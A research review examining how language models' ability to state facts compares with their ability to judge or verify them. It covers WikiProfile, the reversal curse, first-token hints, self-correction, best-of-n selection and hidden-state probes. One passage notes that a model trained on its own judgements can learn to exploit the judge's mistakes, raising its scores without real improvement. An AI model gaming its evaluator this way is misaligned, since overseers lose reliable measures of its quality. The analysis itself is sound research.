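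For the oldest events, the models often could neither state the fact nor judge it. For somewhat later ones, they could judge it but not state it, and for recent ones they could usually do both. They reached this last stage earliest for share values and never reached it for lottery numbers. This fits the idea that judging a fact requires less exposure to it than stating it does, though the year is only a rough proxy for exposure. Partial memory could also explain why the models could judge some facts they couldn't state. A model that remembers roughly how many points a team scored can reject a score that is ten points off without knowing the exact score.

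In the dispute between Alice and Bob over a 2013 basketball score, GPT 5.4 has a 70% chance of accepting only Alice's correct score if its verdicts on the two scores are independent. If they aren't, that chance could be anywhere from 68% to 80%, and the chance that it accepts only Bob's could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. When asked for the score directly, the model gives Alice's half the time, which Davidson and colleagues call a coin flip. But its wrong answers would seldom match Bob's score, so they would usually leave the dispute unsettled.

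A second model is a weaker check than it might seem. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong share value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The table gives each model's averages over the three sets of facts. The last column is the sum of the two rates before it minus one, which corrects verification for guessing.

| Model | Generation | Accepts right answer | Rejects wrong answer | Verification, corrected |
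|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The smaller models were made by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap, because the difference between balanced accuracy and generation grows from 0.28 to 0.39 in the GPT family and from 0.18 to 0.31 in the Gemini family. But these figures aren't corrected for guessing. After correction, verification is within 0.05 of generation in five of the six models, as it would be if each model correctly judged only the facts it could state and guessed the rest.

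There could still be a real gap for some facts, such as the 2013 basketball scores, that is not visible in these averages if verdicts on harder facts are worse than chance, as they can be with GPT 5.4 nano. Some verdicts were also not based on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers because statements in such prompts are often accurate, and rejected another because it was likely a test for hallucination.

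Distillation has a clearer effect on bias in the Gemini family. The largest model accepts right answers about as often as it rejects wrong ones, while the smallest accepts 78% of right answers and rejects 56% of wrong ones. But the distilled models are also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because GPT 5.4 nano declined most of the open questions about less-covered facts, while no model declined to judge an answer.

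Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed generation scores by no more than 0.01 in any model, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of right answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. Reasoning may still help recall, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of facts directly but only 11–12% with thinking.

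To look for superseded answers in these models, Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week. Some of the wrong songs were random picks from the top ten, and others had held the same rank in a nearby week. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting a song from a nearby week were about 40% lower than for a random one. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks.

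The researchers interpret this as a milder form of the multi-verse state. But Gemini 3 Flash confused the right week with later weeks about as often as with earlier ones, and a song that hadn't yet reached the rank can't be an outdated answer. Uncertainty about exact dates would explain those errors just as well. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks, which fits the researchers' interpretation better.

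## Tests of recognising facts and recalling them

Researchers testing a finished model can't control its training data, but they can choose which candidate answers to show it. Several groups have done this to compare how well models recognise a right answer with how well they recall it, and to find out why recall fails.

### A poor writer that checks facts well

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, had four models complete sentences and write short paragraphs about subjects covered in Wikipedia. Human checkers compared the output with Wikipedia. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, was the least accurate. Wikipedia fully supported none of its 25 paragraphs, and only a third of its sentence completions were true, compared with 90% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

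FLAN-T5 did best overall at judging statements when each came with ten Wikipedia passages. On FM2, a set of claims from an adversarial game, it judged 82.0% correctly, compared with 79.1% for ChatGPT and 77.5% for GPT-3.5.

ChatGPT overtook FLAN-T5 when the models had to judge claims from memory. On FM2, ChatGPT scored 66.7% and FLAN-T5 scored 59.5%. Accepting every claim would score 49.4%. FLAN-T5 was good at comparing a statement with a passage, but it relied heavily on the passage. On another set of claims, its accuracy fell to 9.4% when the only evidence was a made-up sentence supporting the wrong verdict, compared with 24.0% for ChatGPT.

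The well-known contrast is between writing from memory and judging claims with encyclopedia passages supplied, which isn't the generation-verification gap. More recent tests supply no passages for either task. They also cover much stronger models. When these models make errors about facts in Wikipedia, it is seldom because they never learned the fact.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues built one such test, WikiProfile, for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

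Two of the ten questions test encoding, the researchers' term for whether the model has stored the fact at all. In these, the model sees the article up to the point where Paterson's name appears, then either continues the text or answers a question about who the bassist was. Four open questions test recall without the article. Two are direct and ask for the bassist, and two are reversed and ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other is worded conversationally. The last four questions test recognition, using multiple-choice versions of the open questions with four options each.

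The researchers asked each of 13 models every question eight times, with and without thinking (the intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers). A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking. It can recall an encoded fact if it passes all four open questions.

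| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. Model size helped encoding more than recall. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

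Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from their definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly used to train these models, so the near-perfect encoding scores are weak evidence about facts recorded only in more obscure places.

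### What counts as encoded

WikiProfile tests whether a model has encoded a fact by having it generate the answer. The model is given the article text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words, which makes this easier. The researchers tried to exclude answers that the text gives away, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. A fact counts as encoded if the model can state it when given the original context, and as not recalled if the model can't reliably state it without that context. Both tests require generation, so the difference between them isn't a gap between generating and judging.

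Calderon and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the knowledge that other researchers have found only by probing models' hidden states. A model might state such a fact if given the right prompt. WikiProfile can't test this directly because it uses only the models' outputs, but it does show that failing to answer one question is poor evidence that a model can't express the fact at all.

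Changing the format or wording of a prompt affects recall in some cases but not in others. Jang and colleagues' small models could state a newly learned capital in one format but not in another. In WikiProfile, the researchers compared the article-like wording with the conversational one in 104 separate tests and found no significant difference. The finished models in WikiProfile had been trained on far more kinds of question than Jang's small models, which may be why rewording affected them less.

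How well known a fact is matters much more. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the rare facts and 98% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 53% of the rare ones and 78% of the popular ones without thinking. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern, with a difference of 5 points in encoding and 21 in recall.

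These results suggest that models' errors about rare facts in Wikipedia now come more from failures of recall than from a lack of capacity, which people often blame. The researchers compared rare and popular facts only on encoding and recall, so WikiProfile doesn't show whether the models recognise the rare facts they can't recall.

### Reversed questions

Recall also depends on the direction of a question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models failed to answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Larger models did no better. But when the statement was in the prompt, models could work out the reverse.

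Models' failures on reversed tasks seem to come partly from how they learn to predict text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. Changing Llama's training method raised its score by about 70 points.

These experiments tested only whether models could produce the answer. WikiProfile also tests whether they can recognise it. The table gives the share of encoded facts for which each of three models, without thinking, passed both wordings.

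| Model | Open, direct | Open, reversed | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% |

With open questions, 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reversed version. With multiple choice, nine did better on the reversed version and the other four did about equally well on both. The comparison was restricted to encoded facts, which could favour direct questions because they have the same answers as the encoding test. But the researchers found the same pattern when they included all the facts.

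*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, and that the models have learned the association in both directions. The multiple-choice scores don't establish that, because a model that had learned the association in only one direction could also pick the right option. Suppose a model has learned only to get from "Love and Money" to "Bobby Paterson". It can't answer an open question that names Paterson and asks for the band. But if "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist and check that the name matches the one in the question.

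The test also can't show what a model does with a fact it has read in only one order, because other pages may well mention Paterson first and the band second. That may be why the reversed scores here are only 6 to 9 points lower, whereas Llama got no reversed questions right in the controlled experiment.

The table also shows that recognition helped little on direct questions. GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher on recognition than on recall, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower, even though the recognition questions included the right answer. For these two models, nearly all the advantage of recognition comes from the reversed questions.

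### Guessing and elimination

WikiProfile presents each multiple-choice question eight times with the four options shuffled, and a model must get at least five of the eight right for both wordings. A model that picks at random has about a 3% chance of doing so for one wording.

Elimination is a bigger problem. In the Love and Money example, the options for the bassist are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that has learned that Grant played guitar and Kerr played drums in Friends Again can rule them out without having learned anything about Paterson. If it then picks between the other two at random each time, it passes a question about 36% of the time. If it consistently picks the same one, it has an even chance of passing both wordings.

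The reversed version of the example is easier still. Its options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question is which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, so a model can rule out Friends Again from the wording alone.

Reversed questions sometimes include extra details so that only one answer fits. Many films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question about one of them also names its director. These details make the other options easier to reject. This might explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did better on reversed questions than on direct ones in the multiple-choice test, which would be strange if they were simply recognising the same facts.

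The researchers found the same overall pattern when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. This comparison rules out some differences between direct and reversed questions, but it doesn't make the wrong options equally plausible. Asking the models to judge each option separately would better test whether they can verify these facts.

### Supplying the first token

If a model has learned an answer but can't recall it, a small hint might be enough. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar hint on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Their main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, so that the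 hint was never the whole answer.

On three sets of English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40–50% for every model, including the largest, except the three weakest. Starting the reply with a random token made every model less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from how the model starts its answer.

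But the first token also gives away information about the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. In about 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the correct first token was already among those the model rated likely, so the hint mainly helped it choose between its candidates. Among the other 57% of errors, the hint still corrected 40%, and it could most easily have done so here by giving the answer away.

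Sok and colleagues therefore ran a crossed-cue control on four models, using questions whose correct first token was not among the model's likely ones. They paired questions that needed the same kind of answer, such as a place, and tried each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They then compared the cases in which the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities. A model that has no information about the 1900 Olympics should complete "P" as Paris and "L" as London with similar confidence.

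The models followed right and wrong starts about equally often. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of the questions when given the right start and on 78% when given the wrong one. However, all four models tended to continue the right start with more confidence, measured by the average entropy of the continuation. The last three columns show how often the model's answer exactly matched an accepted one.

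| Model | More confident after the right start | Right with no hint | Right after the start it continued more confidently | Right after the right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

The preference looks modest, since chance in the first column of percentages is 50%. It is stronger when the model can complete the answer. The wrong start almost never led to a right answer, so choosing a start at random would give about half the score in the last column. Choosing the start by confidence kept between 75% and 84% of the right answers.

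Sok and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a correct start that they fail to produce. This is recognition in a loose sense, because the models never judged whether an answer was true. The control also matches the type of answer but not the topic. A question about a Norwegian river might be paired with one about a Chinese river, and a token that begins a Norwegian name could lead to a more confident continuation even if the model hadn't identified the river in question. Matching the starting probabilities reduces this problem but may not remove it.

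Even if the models recognise the right start to an answer, they can't easily use that to find it. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the answer it was most confident in, accuracy rose only about as much as with a standard search for likely answers, even though two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates. The model continued the right start more confidently than most of the alternatives, but usually less confidently than the wrong start it had chosen itself.

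### Whether reasoning helps

Results on WikiProfile suggest that thinking helps models recall facts. With thinking, GPT-5's recall of the facts it had encoded rose from 53% to 79% for rare facts and from 78% to 94% for popular ones. On open questions about encoded facts, its score rose from 74% to 93% for reversed questions and from 83% to 95% for direct ones. GPT-5 recalled slightly more of the reversed facts with thinking than it had recognised without it.

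One of the three explanations Calderon and colleagues considered is that thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, so that one is occasionally right. That wouldn't be enough to pass, because the model has to answer each of the four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

Thinking might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the answer. For example, a model that writes down what it knows about the early history of the band Oasis may then remember the club where they first played. The researchers favour retrieval because thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded, but at most about 20% of those it hadn't. This comparison supports retrieval but doesn't rule out inference, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably also knows less about the subject and so has less to reason from.

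WikiProfile measures these gains by comparing thinking with no thinking at all. Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium reasoning effort and found that the increase barely changed how often models could state a fact. Both results could hold if the benefit comes from the first few steps of reasoning, since it would then appear at both low and medium effort.

The facts also differ in how many related facts can help a model recall them. A model can recall a bassist's name through the band's other members and its earlier history, but few related facts lead to a particular lottery number or closing share price. The scoring may also enlarge the effect in WikiProfile. If a model gets three questions right every time and the fourth in four of its eight attempts, one more right answer turns a failure into a success, though it would hardly change an average.

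How much reasoning helps also depends on the kind of model. Thinking recovered about 64% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall directly. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B, when prompted to reason step by step, recovered only about 34% and 21%. Sok and colleagues found something similar in the Gemma 3 family, where accuracy after a single attempt at step-by-step reasoning was well below accuracy with the first-token hint. When a right answer in any of 16 attempts counted, the models with at least a billion parameters did slightly better than with the hint, so reasoning often reached the right answer in some attempts, but not reliably.

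Sok and colleagues also use those 16 attempts to argue that the hint recovers facts the model has stored. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint corrected, compared with about 44% of those it didn't. They describe this as WikiProfile's criterion for showing that a fact is encoded, but WikiProfile tests encoding without thinking, because a model that reasons might infer or guess an answer it hasn't stored. One right answer in 16 attempts is also a much lower bar than a majority of eight. The overlap shows that hints and reasoning tend to correct the same errors, but it is weaker evidence that the model had stored the answers.

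## Tests of models judging their own output

A model uses the same weights to write an answer and to judge it, so a single false association can cause an error in both. In the Volvo example, Gemma 2 9B favoured the wrong answer "BMW" when writing and still gave it a P(True) of 0.94 when judging. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that models could catch many of their own errors, but several later studies found that models gained almost nothing from judging their own work. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things.

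### Sorting answers to different questions

Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) to have models judge their own answers. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school maths problems and short programs. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones.

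Answers that the models gave a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than their answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that, as models grow, they improve faster at judging answers than at writing them. The models also judged short answers better when the prompt listed five of their own answers before asking about one of them. The list may have helped simply by showing which answer came up most often.

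These results are hard to interpret because they pool answers to different questions. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy questions, which a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it answers correctly 10% of the time. If P(True) is high for every answer to an easy question and low for every answer to a hard one, keeping only the answers with a high P(True) raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, even though P(True) doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. It would help a model decide when to say "I don't know", but not which answer to give.

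Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, before writing an answer, whether they would get a question right. On new trivia questions, the largest model separated those it usually got right from the others with an AUC of 0.86. With no further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on story completion. This ability may come partly from recognizing which questions are hard in general. But when the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. A probe trained on a model's own answers could pick up either the general difficulty of a question or the model's own chance of answering it correctly.

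### Choosing, judging and explaining

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) removed the effect of question difficulty by having models choose between two answers to the same question. They fine-tuned five OpenAI models to write answers, judge whether an answer contained flaws, and write critiques pointing out a flaw. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Other tasks included adding six-digit numbers and finding values that satisfy a logical formula.

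The researchers compared three scores for each model. The first was the average quality of a single answer. The second was the quality of whichever of two answers the model rated higher in its yes/no verdicts. The third was the quality of whichever answer had the less serious valid flaw, based on critiques the model wrote of each. People checked the critiques of summaries, and a program checked those on the other tasks.

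Choosing an answer by verdict beat taking a single answer on every task except those the models couldn't do at all. Verdicts also beat critiques on summaries and logical formulas, but critiques did better on addition and on a reading comprehension test. Verdicts' advantage on summaries didn't shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words.

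They also mention a less interesting explanation. The models learned from summaries by many human writers, some of whom made more mistakes than others, so a model's verdict could depend on whose style a summary resembled. The test favours critiques in a different way, because the outside check discards invalid ones, so the model can try out objections with little penalty.

### Rejecting its own explanation

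In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found errors that models made when writing but not when judging. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

The models usually began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 isn't prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it wasn't. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false explanations and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

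Zhang and colleagues explain this by the order in which the models write. A model that starts with "No" has to answer a hard question within the computation for one token, and theoretical results suggest that this is too little to test large numbers for primality. The model then continues with text consistent with the "No". In a new conversation, it can judge the false claim without the earlier "No" in its context.

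The detection rates call for some caution because every explanation in the test was false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The models' low accuracy on the original questions, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, is also hard to interpret because all the questions in each set had the same correct answer. A model that always answered "No" would score 0% on the prime number questions and 100% on the senator questions.

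Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to zero on the questions about senators, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a claim it would reject if asked about it separately. Models that reason before answering therefore avoid committing to an answer too early, but they can still build on a mistake in their reasoning.

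*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looks for the same effect in longer answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, to 2.85 in the largest. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, it rose from 1.08 to 1.71. This restriction excludes topics the model got entirely wrong, but a model may also know one part of a topic less well than another, which would make errors cluster without any snowballing. The ratio can also rise because larger models make fewer isolated errors.

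### Writing well and reading badly

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that a model's ability to write something doesn't depend on understanding it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses for 13 language datasets, which included dialogue, summaries and common sense, and human workers rated whether each response was acceptable. The models and a group of people also had to pick the right response from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing.

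The paradox is about how models compare with people, so a model can fit it and still judge better than it writes. Suppose a model writes acceptable responses 85% of the time and picks the right one 90% of the time, while people score 80% and 98%. The model writes better than people and judges worse than they do, but its judging score is still higher than its writing score. Judging scores also depended heavily on which wrong responses were offered. In a summarisation test, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

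A second set of tests did use the models' own writing. Each model wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. The models often answered incorrectly, and people who read the same passages did better. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one. This error is a failure of reading comprehension. The story doesn't have to be true, so the test is little evidence of whether a model can recognise its own false claims about the world.

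### Picking the best of several answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested self-judgement more directly. They had 14 models write several answers to each question and choose the best, then compared the chosen answers with random picks from the same set. A random pick is as good on average as a single new answer, so the difference measures how much a model gains by judging its answers.

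The tests covered maths, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions. The gain was statistically significant in only two cases, both on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The table shows some of the TriviaQA results, along with those for two extra models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, whose pretraining focused on restoring missing text.

| Model | Random answer right | Chosen answer right | Change in points |
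|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% | −16.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% | +3.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 58.8% | 55.4% | −3.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1% | 69.2% | +2.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% | +0.2 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 28.7% | 34.5% | +5.8 |
| Flan-UL2 | 52.7% | 56.9% | +4.2 |

The average change on trivia was −1.0 points for the 14 main models, but +0.2 excluding LLaMA-2 7B. That model did much worse than random picking would have. This may be partly because the researchers counted an unreadable reply as a choice of the worst answer, though such replies were usually rare. The strongest models gained slightly in nearly every test.

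Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to continue text may partly explain the small gains, since both Flan models improved significantly on trivia. They caution that these models also differ from the others in their training data. Their other experiment supports a simpler explanation, that the models could judge answers but had trouble detecting their own mistakes. When the wrong trivia answers were replaced with right answers to unrelated questions, the models chose the correct answer far more often.

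### What choosing between two answers can gain

A small gain doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is poor, because the candidates may leave it little to choose between. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive a formula that separates the two effects. Suppose two answers to the same prompt have qualities between 0 and 1 that differ by |Δ|, and the judge picks the better one with probability *q*. Compared with picking at random, choosing the better answer gains half the difference and choosing the worse one loses half. The expected gain for this pair is

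*q* × |Δ|/2 − (1 − *q*) × |Δ|/2 = |Δ| × (*q* − ½).

Averaging over all pairs gives

gain = μ × ν.

Here μ is the average difference in quality between the two answers, and ν is the judge's average accuracy minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If the two answers differ by 0.4 on average and the judge's weighted accuracy is 70%, the gain is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A perfect judge would gain 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The formula holds for any judge, including a probe that scores the two answers from hidden states.

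For answers that are either right or wrong, μ is the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is right. If a model has the same chance *p* of answering every question correctly, this share is 2*p*(1 − *p*). With a perfect judge, a model that is right 50% of the time would gain 25 percentage points, but one that is right 95% of the time would gain less than 5. The gain is smaller still if the model makes the same mistakes each time. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong gains nothing, even with a perfect judge.

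This helps to explain the results of Jiang and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo solved 93.6% of the maths problems before choosing between two candidate answers and 94.3% after. A perfect judge could have gained at most 6 points, and probably less, since the model would have failed some problems every time. The researchers also sampled the answers in a way that favoured the most probable ones, which tends to make them more alike. We can therefore learn little from the small gain about how well GPT-4-turbo judges maths.

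For facts, the formula implies that self-judging helps most when a model gives the right answer in some attempts but not in others. If the model has firmly learned a wrong answer, it gives that answer each time and has nothing better to choose. Davidson's models went through a stage in which they could judge invented facts but hardly ever state them, and choosing among their own answers would hardly have helped at that stage. A model that states the right name in 2% of attempts gains at most 2 percentage points from choosing between two answers. A model can therefore have a large generation-verification gap and still gain almost nothing from self-judging. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that one is right, but also gives the judge more wrong answers to reject.

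### Revising an answer

In many methods, a model reviews its answer and writes a new one, which requires it to judge and generate again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with and without outside help. In the tests with help, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct one. Without help, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of revision on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

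| Model and test | First answer | Revised with help | Revised without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Revision with help can't lower a score, because the model never has the chance to change a right answer. On a multiple-choice test, the model also learns that the option it picked is wrong, which makes the next guess easier. Revision without help lowered accuracy in all four cases. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed one, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

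When an accurate model revises its answers, it has many more right answers to make wrong than wrong ones to fix. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, fixing half the errors would add about 2.3 points, but changing just 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. Revision therefore requires a judge that very rarely rejects a right answer, while a judge that is right more than half the time is good enough for choosing between two answers.

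Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning, but their results also reflect how easily a prompt can lead a model to change its answer. When they prompted Llama-2 to "report any serious problems", its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round. When they prompted it to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 58%. On the common-sense questions, however, the second prompt reduced accuracy more than the first.

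The researchers also compared self-judgement with majority voting, which needs no judge. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each maths problem and then debated their answers for two rounds, giving nine responses in all. This method was 83.0% accurate, while taking the most common of nine separate answers was 88.2% accurate. Voting works well when right answers agree and wrong ones vary, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

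Unlike many newer models, the models in these tests had not learned to reason at length before answering, so their low scores don't show how well current models can revise their work.

### Learning from self-judgement

Larger models seem to benefit more from judging their own output. Motwani and colleagues report that *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the generation-verification gap grows with model size on tasks whose answers can be checked, and they saw a similar pattern in fiction. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and select the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the selected stories to single attempts. Its preference was stronger for the larger model and when there were more stories to choose from.

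The researchers then trained the smaller model on judgements of its stories made by its original version. They introduced 13 criteria, such as plot and originality, one at a time. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own judgement, though the criteria came from the researchers. The result concerns the aesthetic gap, so it doesn't show that a model could correct its factual errors in the same way.

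Training can also eliminate the gain it depends on. The stories can become so alike that μ falls towards zero, or they can improve until the judge can no longer tell them apart and ν falls towards zero. If the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, ν can become negative, meaning the judge tends to prefer worse stories. When Motwani and colleagues trained with a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the scores kept rising while an outside judge saw no consistent improvement. Some of the stories contained stray non-English tokens.

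A model judging answers may also favour its own over people's or other models'. Jiang and colleagues left GPT-4-turbo out of their instruction-following test to avoid this bias, because GPT-4 graded the answers. This bias would make a model a poor judge between its own answer and a person's, but it needn't affect a choice between two of the model's own answers, since the model could favour both equally.

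## Hidden-state scores compared with model outputs

A model's verdict on an answer depends on the prompt and on a choice between a couple of tokens, so it can be wrong even if the hidden states contain enough information to judge the answer correctly. Researchers test for this by training a probe on the hidden states and comparing the probe's verdicts with the model's.

### Training a probe

Training starts with a set of statements labelled true or false, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". The researcher feeds each one to the model and copies the hidden state at one token and one layer. The token has to come late in the statement, because a hidden state depends only on the text up to and including that token. At "France", the model hasn't yet processed the word that makes the statement true or false.

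A probe's performance also depends on which layer it uses. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes to judge logical conclusions in Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model. The probes' AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 but about 0.95 by layer 16.

The simplest way to build a probe from these hidden states is to use the difference of means. The researcher separately averages the hidden states of the true statements (μ_T) and the false ones (μ_F), then scores a new statement with hidden state *h* as *h*·(μ_T − μ_F). Logistic regression instead fits the weights so that the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

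The difference of means and logistic regression can give different weights. Suppose one number in the hidden state is on average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones but varies by about 10 within each group, while another is 0.5 higher but varies by only 0.1. The difference of means gives the first number twice the weight of the second, while logistic regression gives more weight to the second because it separates true from false statements more reliably.

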